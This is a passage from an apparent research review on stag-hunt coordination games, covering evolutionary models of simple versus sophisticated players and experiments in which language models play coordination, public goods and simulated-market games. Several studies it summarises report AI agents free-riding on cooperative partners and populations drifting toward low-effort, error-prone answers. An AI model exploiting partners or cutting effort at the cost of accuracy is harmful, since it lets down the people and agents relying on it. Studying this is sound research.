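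These simulations do not test whether slow learners could invade a population of fast ones. Both members of an error-free pair end up taking the same action, so they share any gain from slow learning, and the pairs do not compete with one another. If only the final outcome counted, as in Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, slow learners would probably spread, because they would do better than fast ones against either type. Two slow learners would earn about 0.9 in rescaled payoffs, two fast ones about 0.5, and a mixed pair something in between. But a real contest would also have to count payoffs earned during learning, and the simulation results do not include separate figures for the two members of a mixed pair.

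The preprint's description of fast, error-free agents as "perfectly rational" is also misleading. With v = 4 and h = 1, a best responder who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 1 from hare, so two such players would hunt stag from the first round. The fast learner fails because she draws a firm conclusion from very little experience, as some of the few-sample choosers also do.

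The preprint compares its results with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds, with a stag again worth four hares. The pairs hunted stag together in 56 percent of rounds and hare together in 27 percent. The human players did not know the payoffs at first either, but they could watch each other move across a screen and change direction, which makes coordination much easier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether slow learning was responsible.

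### Attitude to risk

An agent may also depart from best responding by liking or disliking risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the expected payoff R of an action with

(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(ρR)].

When ρ is positive, the agent gives good outcomes more weight than their probability warrants and so seeks risk, while a negative ρ makes it overweight bad outcomes and avoid risk. As ρ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff. Agents revise their actions one at a time and, except for occasional mistakes, choose the action with the higher value.

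Mohammadi and colleagues proved that, when mistakes become very rare and the population is large, there is a single critical value of ρ for each stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter does worse than any hare hunter. Above it the population spends almost all its time at joint stag, and below it at joint hare. For a fixed hare payoff, their formula for the share of stag hunters at which an agent is indifferent becomes

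(e^(ρh) − 1) / (e^(ρv) − 1).

If agents make mistakes at the same rate however much they lose by them, the population favours stag when the share of stag hunters needed to make stag the better choice is below one half. With payoffs of 4 and 3 and risk-neutral agents, that share is 0.75. In a population of 100, it would take 75 mistakes to move everyone from hare to stag but only 25 to move them back, so hare prevails. With ρ = 1, the share drops to 0.36 and stag prevails. The critical value of ρ is about 0.61, where an agent values an even chance of 4 or nothing as highly as a certain 3.

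With v = 5 and h = 2, risk-neutral agents already favour stag, and hare prevails only if ρ is below about −0.16. In the coordination-II game, joint stag pays most, and hunting stag also has the better worst case, because a player who is deserted does better than the one who deserts. Mohammadi and colleagues call such an equilibrium super-dominant and show that the population selects it whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

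The theorem assumes that everyone in the population has the same ρ, so it does not show that risk-seekers would outcompete other agents. Suppose hunting stag together yields 4 each, hunting hare yields 3, and 60 percent of partners hunt stag. An agent with a ρ just above 0.61 hunts stag and earns 2.4 on average, while a risk-neutral agent hunts hare and earns 3. A population of risk-seekers does better in the long run than a population of risk-neutral agents, but an individual risk-seeker may earn less than a risk-neutral agent until stag hunting is common enough.

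### Complexity costs and changing games

Simple players have a more direct advantage if complicated behaviour takes energy or time. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* compares players who always take one action with players who work out a best response to each partner. The optimizers may also want their partner's payoff to be higher or lower. In the basic model, each player chooses a number, and her choice helps or harms the other. If optimizing carries no penalty, some players of each kind are neutrally stable, but none is evolutionarily stable. With any penalty, however small, the only evolutionarily stable player is one who always takes the game's Nash equilibrium action.

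That result assumes a game with a single equilibrium, so it does not cover the stag hunt. But in the stag hunt too, as in Dridi's model, players who give up some payoff to be flexible cannot invade either permanent stag hunters or permanent hare hunters.

Complexity costs therefore protect a bad convention as well as a good one. Without them, mutants with a secret handshake could invade a population that always hunts hare. The mutants would earn 2 against residents, as the residents do, and 3 more whenever they met each other. If recognizing each other has a cost, the mutants earn less than the residents while they are rare, so a very small group of them dies out.

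Flexible players do better when the game varies. In the model's second version, players face two games and lose some payoff for each distinct action they use, while optimizers take one deduction for a single rule and a small extra one for calculating. In simulations with populations of ten, optimizers took over when the deduction per action was large enough. In one series, 0.0015 per action was enough, against 0.00001 for optimizing. With smaller deductions per action, populations often alternated between optimizers and players with a separate action for each game. A player with one fixed action still won when the two games were nearly identical, or when almost every encounter was the same game.

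Suppose that in a stag hunt with changing conditions, a joint stag yields 5 in half of all encounters and only 1 in the other half, when stags are scarce, while a hare always yields 2. Permanent stag hunters average 3. A player among them who hunts stag only when stags are plentiful averages 3.5, so she can invade as long as her flexibility reduces her payoff by less than 0.5 per encounter. A rule with one action for each condition achieves the same 3.5 without optimizing, before any deductions. In the model, this rule is the better choice unless calculating reduces the payoff by less than keeping a second action in the repertoire does.

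Such rules fail if new situations keep arriving. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) argues that this is why people evolved the ability to learn what others want. A player who has learned a partner's preferences in one game can use them in a game that neither has played before. Robalino and Robson find that this gives her a clear advantage over less sophisticated players, even if the ability carries a small penalty.

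### When simplicity wins, ties or loses

The table sets these results for the stag hunt beside those for two-sample choosers. The hare payoff is fixed unless otherwise stated.

| Simpler player | More sophisticated rival | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample chooser | Best responder | Keeps the rival out if v > 2h, but not if v < 2h |
| Level-1 reasoner | Deeper reasoner without errors | Tie |
| Level-1 reasoner | Deeper reasoner with errors at each step | Wins |
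| Permanent stag hunter, once common | Flexible player | Tie if flexibility is free, wins if it has a cost, loses if stags are often scarce and flexibility is cheap |
| Less effective learner (β = 1) | More effective learner (β = 5) | Loses with v = 5 and h = 2, survives beside the rival with v = 4 and h = 3 or with S = −0.8 and T = 0.9 |
| Slow learner | Fast learner | Settles on stag more often, but the models have not put the two in competition |

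Ties between simple and sophisticated players are common because a stag hunt has only two actions, and any two players who both hunt stag get the best payoff. A sophisticated player can't do better than a simple one who already does this. Small differences in effort or reliability then decide who wins, and they usually favour the simpler player, though they can favour her just as much when everyone hunts hare.

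To do better than a tie without relying on costs or errors, a simple player has to change what her partner does. Two-sample choosers and ineffective learners both do this by sometimes hunting stag when the odds are against it. Whether they profit depends on what happens before the partner switches to stag. In Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, the early failures are imaginary and partners know each other's type, so the simple player gets the full benefit of the switch. In Couto and colleagues' model, every failed hunt counts toward her payoff, and the partner may take hares at her expense.

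More sophisticated players win when the right action keeps changing and they must work it out each time. They also win when effective learners would have coordinated anyway and a simple player's insensitivity to payoffs only disrupts that coordination, as happens with v = 5 and h = 2. With the same payoffs, two-sample choosers have the advantage over best responders, so even in a single game the outcome depends on in what way a player is simple.

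## How language models play stag hunts, with and without reasoning

Unlike the players in the theoretical models so far, language models, which underlie chatbots and most AI agents, don't follow a procedure that someone wrote down, so researchers have to infer one from their choices. In stag hunts, those choices have ranged from no cooperation to a stag in every round. The result depends heavily on the language model, the wording of the rules and whether the players can exchange even one word beforehand.

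### When every hunter has to take part

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play three rounds of a stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. A hare was worth 3 points, and anyone who hunted stag while another player hunted hare got nothing. If a player thinks each of the other three will independently hunt stag with probability p, the expected score from hunting stag is 10p³, which is higher than the 3 points from hare only if p is above about 0.67.

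The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The cooperation rate was 0 percent in groups with one of each and 52.2 percent in groups made up of two same-family pairs. Players in the paired groups averaged 17.9 points over the three rounds, but their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8. Each player would have earned 9 points by always hunting hare, or 30 if the whole group had always hunted stag.

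Madmoun and Lahlou call this a built-in coordination advantage of same-family groups. But their prompt gave each player only a number and no information about the others, so the models could not tell which players were from their own family. The advantage may come from similar models making similar choices. Two players who each hunt stag half the time catch it in half of their meetings if they always choose alike, but in only a quarter if they choose independently. The makeup of the groups could also matter, since a fully mixed group always includes whichever of the four models hunts hare most often.

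Letting each player broadcast one word before choosing raised the rate to 96.7 percent in the mixed groups and 100 percent in the paired ones. The word was not binding, but it was still informative. A hare in this game is worth 3 points whatever the others do, so a player who intends to hunt hare gains nothing by persuading others to hunt stag.

How well these messages work varies somewhat between experiments. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran the same game with the same four models and one-word messages, for five rounds at a setting that makes the models' output nearly deterministic. With no saboteur in the group, all four players hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. Individual players chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round and 85 percent in the fifth, averaging 89 percent over all five. If their choices had been independent, all four would have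 hunted stag in only 63 percent of rounds. The hare choices therefore tended to fall in the same rounds, as one would expect if failing once makes a group more likely to fail again.

A much smaller model coordinated without messages in a harder game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of qwen2.5:7b play 20 rounds in which a stag hunt succeeded only if all ten joined. Each player got 20 for a successful stag hunt, 12 for hunting hare, and nothing for a failed stag hunt. A best responder would hunt stag only if it thought each of the others was at least 94 percent likely to do so.

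Ilami and Heydari report each group's total payoff, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. A group that always hunted hare would earn 1,540, and one that always hunted stag together would earn 2,566. Groups averaged 2,082 when members learned only whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare. They averaged 2,408 when members could also see what each of the others had done, but the overall relationship between information and payoff was not statistically significant. Ilami and Heydari describe coordination as near-optimal even with the least information, although 2,082 is only about halfway between the all-hare and all-stag payoffs.

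The prompts may explain part of the contrast with the four-player groups. Ilami and Heydari told each model that "everyone earns far more" when the group coordinates on stag. Madmoun and Lahlou told each model that its only objective was to maximize its own score, and described hare as the "safe, low-risk outcome". The ten players were also identical, which makes unanimity easier.

### Stag hunts told as stories

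AI agents at work will seldom see a payoff table. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, 317 of them stag hunts. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the stories from entries in a database of AI risks. In a typical stag hunt, each side decides whether to adopt a safe practice that works only if the other side adopts it too. Each tested model chose for both sides, with no communication between them, and scored a success if both chose the cooperative action.

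On average, models succeeded in 57 percent of the stag hunts, whereas two players choosing at random would succeed in 25 percent. The table gives the success rates of nine of the models, along with their rates of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stories.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
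| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

How often a model cooperates in one game only roughly predicts how often it cooperates in the other. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.54 across all 15 models. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B usually defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and usually cooperate in the stag hunt, where cooperating has the higher payoff if the other player cooperates. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt.

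Larger models did not do better. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 31 percent of the stag hunts, far fewer than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3 30B succeeded in 38 percent, compared with 85 percent for Qwen3 8B. Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and good outcomes across the benchmark.

A model can reason well and still score low, because the safe action may be the better choice. The stories rank the outcomes but give no numbers, so a reader cannot work out how confident a player should be in the other side before cooperating.

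The benchmark also gives some evidence that similar models coordinate better. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, success across all the games was 6 points lower on average than when each model played itself. That difference is much smaller than the gap between 0 and 52.2 percent in the four-player game, where one dissenter was enough to ruin a round.

### A stag hunt in ordinary agent work

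In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a task in which checking a partner's plan takes an agent away from its own work and may help the team only if the partner is equally careful. Two agents each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In the work stage, an agent either answers a question of its own, worth 0.35, or gives up 0.10 to look up the hazard in the other's case and can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly in its own case, and 0.50 more if both choose correctly.

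Suppose that agents who look up a hazard always report it correctly, and that agents choose correctly only when warned. Malenfant shows that the work stage then has these payoffs:

| You | Partner | Your payoff | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the hazard | Looks up the hazard | 0.55 | 1 |
| Look up the hazard | Does own work | −0.10 | S = −2.25 |
| Do own work | Looks up the hazard | 0.50 | T = 0.75 |
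| Do own work | Does own work | 0.35 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt in which both agents do best when both look up the hazard. But looking it up is the better choice for an agent only if its partner will do the same with a probability of more than 90 percent, so working alone is risk-dominant by a wide margin. An agent that works alone also gains when its partner looks up the hazard, because it gets the warning without doing the lookup itself.

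Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the hazard every time, and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 looked it up 90 percent of the time, and its teams succeeded 78 percent of the time. Muse Spark 1.1 looked it up 51 percent of the time, Nemotron-3 Ultra 44 percent, and Claude Fable 5 27 percent. Fable's teams never succeeded. About half of Muse's and Fable's outputs were not in the required format, so part of their failure came from formatting rather than strategy. The 13 smaller open models looked up the hazard anywhere from almost never to 78 percent of the time, but most of them rarely or never achieved team success.

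Malenfant then varied the amount deducted from an agent's payoff for looking up a hazard, which helps show what the stronger models were responding to. With a deduction of up to 0.15, it is an equilibrium for both agents to check. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents still do better if both check than if neither does, but each would do better still by working alone, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither checks.

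GPT-5.6 Sol still looked up the hazard 99 percent of the time at a price of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40. It gave up checking at around the price where checking stops benefiting the pair, well above the price where it stops benefiting the individual agent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate also fell, but more gradually, from 100 percent when looking up was free to 46 percent at 0.30 and 13 percent at 0.40. An agent trying to raise the pair's combined score, which is how Malenfant scored the episodes, would behave this way. A best responder would not, because at any price above 0.15 it does better working alone, however much it trusts its partner.

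### Reasoning and free-riding

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The best-known evidence that this harms cooperation comes from Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their money into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. Each model played this one-round game 100 times.

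| Developer | Model without extended reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Reasoning also lowered contributions within a single model. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the decision in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent, mostly by the fifth or sixth step. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58 percent.

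In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions. Over time, GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate fell from about 58 percent to below 50 percent.

These results do not show that reasoning would harm coordination in a stag hunt. Each unit a player puts into the common pot comes back to her as half a unit, so contributing reduces her own payoff whatever the others do. In a stag hunt with v = 5 and h = 2, however, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff whenever the partner is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. A model that reasons better about its own interest should therefore contribute less to the pot, but it may hunt stag more or less often, depending on what it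 expects its partner to do.

The evidence from stag hunts themselves is limited. Madmoun and Lahlou tried their four-player game with GPT-4o and with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Both models never cooperated when they couldn't communicate and always coordinated when they could. But every model's prompt included an instruction to think step by step, so GPT-4o was reasoning too. Rates of 0 and 100 percent could also hide large differences in how close each model came to changing its choice.

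In the work task, two small reasoning models, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, at first often failed to produce a usable answer. When Malenfant gave them more room to reason by allowing much longer outputs, they answered in the right format far more often but still never achieved team success. All five stronger models could say almost without error which action gave them a higher payoff in a simplified version of the task, but they differed widely in how often they chose it.

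The expectations a model starts with may matter more than how long it reasons. Madmoun and Lahlou had models play several short games, mostly ones in which defection is the equilibrium, before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each short game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson for the players. Players given these lessons averaged 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for players with no earlier games and 251 for players given bland advice instead. In 62 percent of the reasoning they wrote after receiving the lessons, players expected others to defect because earlier players had. Such pessimism could do more lasting damage in a stag hunt, where players who expect defection tend to defect themselves and so confirm each other's expectations.

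### Changing only the reasoning procedure

GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than the amount of reasoning they do, because OpenAI trained them differently. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, instead had one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play repeated games against itself using three procedures. In the first, it simply answered the prompt. In the second, it predicted its partner's next move and chose the best reply. In the third, it picked a hypothesis about its partner's whole strategy at random, favoring more probable ones, and chose the plan that did best against that strategy over future rounds.

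Kang proved that players who use the third procedure eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that their initial beliefs do not rule out what their partners do, and that experience eventually eliminates the wrong hypotheses that would change their plans. Kang also proved that, under similar conditions, players who think only one round ahead eventually reach an equilibrium of the one-round game, whether they sample a hypothesis or reply to their most likely prediction.

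The difference matters most in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is an equilibrium only because players can reward or punish each other later. Thinking only one round ahead leads to defection, while planning further ahead can sustain cooperation. Kang reports that the simulations agree with this prediction in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

The stag hunt meets the theorems' condition on payoffs, but the theorems do not determine whether players will end up hunting stag or hare, since both are equilibria of a single round. Players don't need to look further ahead to keep hunting stag together, but doing so could help them start. Suppose both players are hunting hare, and one hypothesizes that her partner copies her previous move. With v = 5 and h = 2, switching to stag loses her 2 in the first round and gains her 3 in every later one, so a player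 who plans ahead would switch. A player who predicts only the next move would expect her partner to hunt hare again, and would hunt hare herself.

### Which procedure do the models resemble?

Kang argues that even without special instructions, language models tend to sample one possibility and respond to it instead of weighing every possibility by its probability. The argument relies on earlier experiments in which models' choices did not maximize expected payoff given the probabilities they stated. The choices looked more like noisy sampling.

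If this is right, such a model hunts stag with probability x when it thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability x, just as an action sampler who observes one person would. One-sample choosers do the same in the ordinary stag hunt, where best responders can invade them. This would weaken the case that AI agents could hold out as few-sample choosers do.

In the coordination-II game, such a model lacks the advantage that protects one-sample choosers, because it judges both actions against the same imagined partner. Under Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's equations, with S = −1 and T = −1.5, two such models would earn −0.23 from each other on average. A best responder entering their population would earn more than 0, so best responders could invade.

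Fixed-depth reasoning explains only some of the stag-hunt results. A player who reasons to a fixed depth, starting from the assumption that the others choose at random, would hunt hare in both games that require unanimity. In the ten-player game, she would expect 0.04 from stag and 12 from hare. This prediction fits the failures of the mixed groups of four but not the frequent successes of the ten small models. Nor does fixed-depth reasoning explain GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in the work task, where working alone is the better choice against a partner who chooses at random, even when looking up the hazard is free.

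*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models respond to what others do. Groups of two, three or five copies of the same model chose in turn, with each player seeing the choices announced before its own. The payoff was 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for a hare. In most games, the experimenters' program secretly reversed some players' choices, so the number of stag hunters that later players saw varied a good deal. In two-player games without interference, average payoffs came close to the maximum of 4.

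Liu and colleagues compared each choice with a threshold rule. Under this rule, a player uses the announcements so far to estimate how likely others are to hunt stag, and hunts stag if that is the better choice given the estimate. The rule matched 83 to 85 percent of 2,852 choices, depending on the method of estimation. It matched 86 to 96 percent of choices for several of the seven models, but only about 62 percent for Llama-3.1-8b.

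These figures are consistent with best responding, but a player who always hunts stag might match many of the same choices, because stag was common throughout. More informatively, the models became about 50 percentage points more likely to hunt stag as the share of stag hunters they saw rose from none to all. A player with a fixed depth of reasoning who ignored what she saw would not change at all. In a two-player stag hunt, a best responder would go from never hunting stag to always hunting it, and so would a one-sample chooser, though more gradually. The models fall in between, but some of their games needed only one stag hunter for success, which makes everyone's choices less sensitive to what others do.

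The simplified version of the work task seems to give cleaner evidence of best responding. Malenfant paired each model with a scripted partner that always looked up the hazard, and varied the price of a lookup and the model's share of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from working alone to checking at almost exactly the share where checking began to earn them more, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 mostly checked regardless. Fable checked in 98 percent of the cases where doing so lowered its reward, and sometimes wrote that it would lose by checking but that preventing the other agent's unsafe choice took priority.

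However, this experiment cannot distinguish a best responder from an agent that chooses based on a few samples. When the partner always does the same thing, every trial of an action gives the same result, so more trials add no information. The two procedures make different choices only when the partner's behaviour varies.

### A test that would tell them apart

An experimenter could program a partner to hunt stag with probability x, independently in each round, let a model observe it for long enough to learn x, and then count how often the model hunts stag. For a k-sample chooser, this frequency should follow the curve w(x) for k samples. The table shows the predictions of six procedures for three games. The third game is coordination-II with 2.5 subtracted from a player's payoff whenever her partner hunts stag.

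| Procedure | v = 5, h = 2, x = 20% | v = 5, h = 2, x = 45% | v = 4, h = 3, x = 60% | v = 4, h = 3, x = 80% | v = 5, h = 2 with charge, x = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample chooser | 20% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| Two-sample chooser | 36% | 70% | 36% | 64% | 18% |
| Responds to one imagined partner | 20% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Best responder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Responds to the partner's likelier action | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
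| Fixed depth of reasoning (level 1 or higher) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With 100 independent answers for each case, the sampling error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell most of these predictions apart. The experimenter should give the actions neutral names, since a model may recognise the stag hunt from its training data and repeat a textbook answer. The prompts should avoid calling either action safe or cooperative.

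A best responder who makes random mistakes would also produce a gradual curve, so at a single set of payoffs she could look like a sampler. Changing the payoffs would distinguish the two. Raising the reward for a joint stag from 5 to 500 would make the best responder hunt stag far more often at x = 20 percent but would not affect a one-sample chooser. The charge of 2.5 would affect the one-sample chooser but not the best responder.

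## What survives when AI agents are selected and copied

Whether a language model's procedure would spread depends on the procedure itself, on which agents people copy, and on how closely the copies resemble the originals.

Selection requires that individuals vary, that copies inherit the variation, and that some variants succeed more than others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that AI agents in everyday use will meet all three requirements. Agents vary because companies offer different models and users prompt them differently. They inherit variation when new models take over from earlier ones and when agents pick up text from each other. Some succeed more than others because users and companies favour the agents that do their jobs best. Philosophers dispute whether AI evolves by natural selection in the full sense, but an experimenter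 can build the three requirements into a small population.

The stag-hunt models assume that a copy follows the same procedure as its parent, but copying among AI agents is usually looser. A user may copy a friend's choice of model, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), or a plain-language strategy. None of these fixes the procedure completely, because the model still has to interpret them.

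### Strategies handed on as text

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind with groups of 12 agents. In each round, one agent in each pair could give away part of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but the giver could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as a giver. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed for the next generation and six new ones joined them. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote its own strategy. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

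Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, groups of GPT-4o agents became less so, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved only weakly. Even Claude's success depended on how generous the first generation was. The first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources on average in the three runs where cooperation grew, but 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups below some threshold of generosity slide into mutual defection. Five runs are few, but we would expect such a threshold in a stag hunt, where the early level of trust decides which convention takes hold.

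The strategies also became more complicated. One first-generation Claude agent gave 40 percent at first and then the average of the donations it could see, within limits. One tenth-generation agent gave each earlier donation its own weight, punished stinginess with a sliding formula and added a small random adjustment. Writing a long strategy did not reduce an agent's score, so selection did not favour short ones.

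Selection may not have caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, generosity will rise even if generous agents do no better than others. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but left testing it to later work. Their agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so some of the change may have come from planning.

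### A market that charges for errors or for words

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, repeated the criticism and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, they all got the same arithmetic problem, such as subtracting one product of two five-digit numbers from another.

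Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the token condition, wrong answers were not fined, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (word fragment) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

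A neutral condition kept the rewriting but removed the money. Two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. Any trend in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Share of the largest family |
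|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

The payment rules explain why the populations changed so quickly. Where errors brought a fine, an agent gained 100 from a right answer and lost 400 from a wrong one, so it had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37 percent, it lost about 215 a round and went bankrupt within about five rounds. Where tokens cost money, an agent that wrote 309 of them lost 209 a round. At 160 tokens the average agent still lost 60 a round, but it lasted much longer than agents that wrote more.

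Selection was strongest in the token condition. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts there contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Where errors led to a fine, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

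Selection may not explain all of the rise in accuracy, because accuracy and length also rose in the neutral condition, where nothing was rewarded. Neither of those rises was statistically significant with ten runs, but Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Final accuracy was still clearly higher when errors were fined than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. The fall in both accuracy and token use under the token charge is much stronger evidence of selection, since it went against any drift caused by the rewriting.

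Nobody told the agents how the market paid, and they had no memory or feedback, so short answers spread without any agent trying to save money. Accuracy collapsed as a side effect, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82.

This experiment shows that selection can quickly favour a low-effort procedure over a better one when the market charges for effort but not for mistakes. It does not show that low-effort procedures would win a stag hunt, because the agents did not play a coordination game. No agent's earnings depended on another agent's answer, so a procedure's value did not depend on how many others used it.

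In a stag hunt, poor choices also reduce an agent's payoff. Suppose reasoning lowers an agent's payoff by c per meeting but raises the chance that both agents hunt stag, rather than both hunting hare, by q. Reasoning then increases the agent's net payoff only if q is greater than c/(v − h). With payoffs of v = 5 for a joint stag and h = 2 for a joint hare, reasoning that takes 0.3 from the payoff must raise that chance by more than 10 percentage points. If agents already hunt stag together without reasoning, even a tiny deduction for reasoning favours those that don't reason, just as the deduction for each trial favoured permanent stag hunters over few-sample choosers.

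### Users who copy each other's choices

Companies and users can also select agents by changing which one they use. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, collective or selfish. For each combination of model and attitude in each game, the model had already written 512 strategies in words and turned them into short programs. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64.

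After each generation of games, every user compared results with one other user. If the other user's payoff was higher by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user copied that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This favors success only weakly, since a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of copying from 50 to 52.5 percent. The user then drew a new program at random from those with the same model and attitude, rather than copying the other user's program. Willis and colleagues chose this rule because people often don't know what strategy their own assistant follows.

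The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, from 100 runs of each game and group size. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 percent at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
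| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Small groups did well there mainly because 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, whose programs preserved the stock in groups of four even when most had a selfish attitude. In groups of 64, selfish users were a large majority in every game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some, by chance, consist entirely of collective users. These groups earn more, and other users copy their members.

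The collective risk game comes closest to a stag hunt, because it too has a threshold. If at least half the group contributes, every member gets 2. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more whatever happens, so contributing helps her only when her contribution is the one that reaches the threshold. The game differs from a stag hunt in rewarding free-riders, who get 3 in a successful group while contributors get 2. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by leaving others to do the hunting, at least when a hare has a fixed value.

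Large groups, at 23 percent welfare, did no better than if nobody had ever contributed. By the game's payoffs, a group of 64 with no contributors would score about 24 percent, because the scale starts at the lowest possible total, which comes from a group that just misses the threshold and wastes its contributions. A group of four with no contributors would score 14 percent. Small groups scored 57 percent, so they often reached the threshold.

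These results compare selfish and collective attitudes, not more and less sophisticated programs. The same models wrote both kinds of program, and the selfish ones were not systematically simpler. The copying rule is still relevant to the stag hunt, because if users copy a model without copying its strategy, a successful strategy carries over only to the extent that the model tends to produce it again.

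### Which models last when shares follow payoffs

Researchers can measure how models do against each other and then calculate which would spread, without simulating users. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. Every model played every other model and itself three times in each combination of seats. Tewolde and colleagues then used the resulting procedure matrix to run 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which discusses the same project, Tewolde justifies the method by suggesting that people may copy, choose or use an agent more when it earns more.

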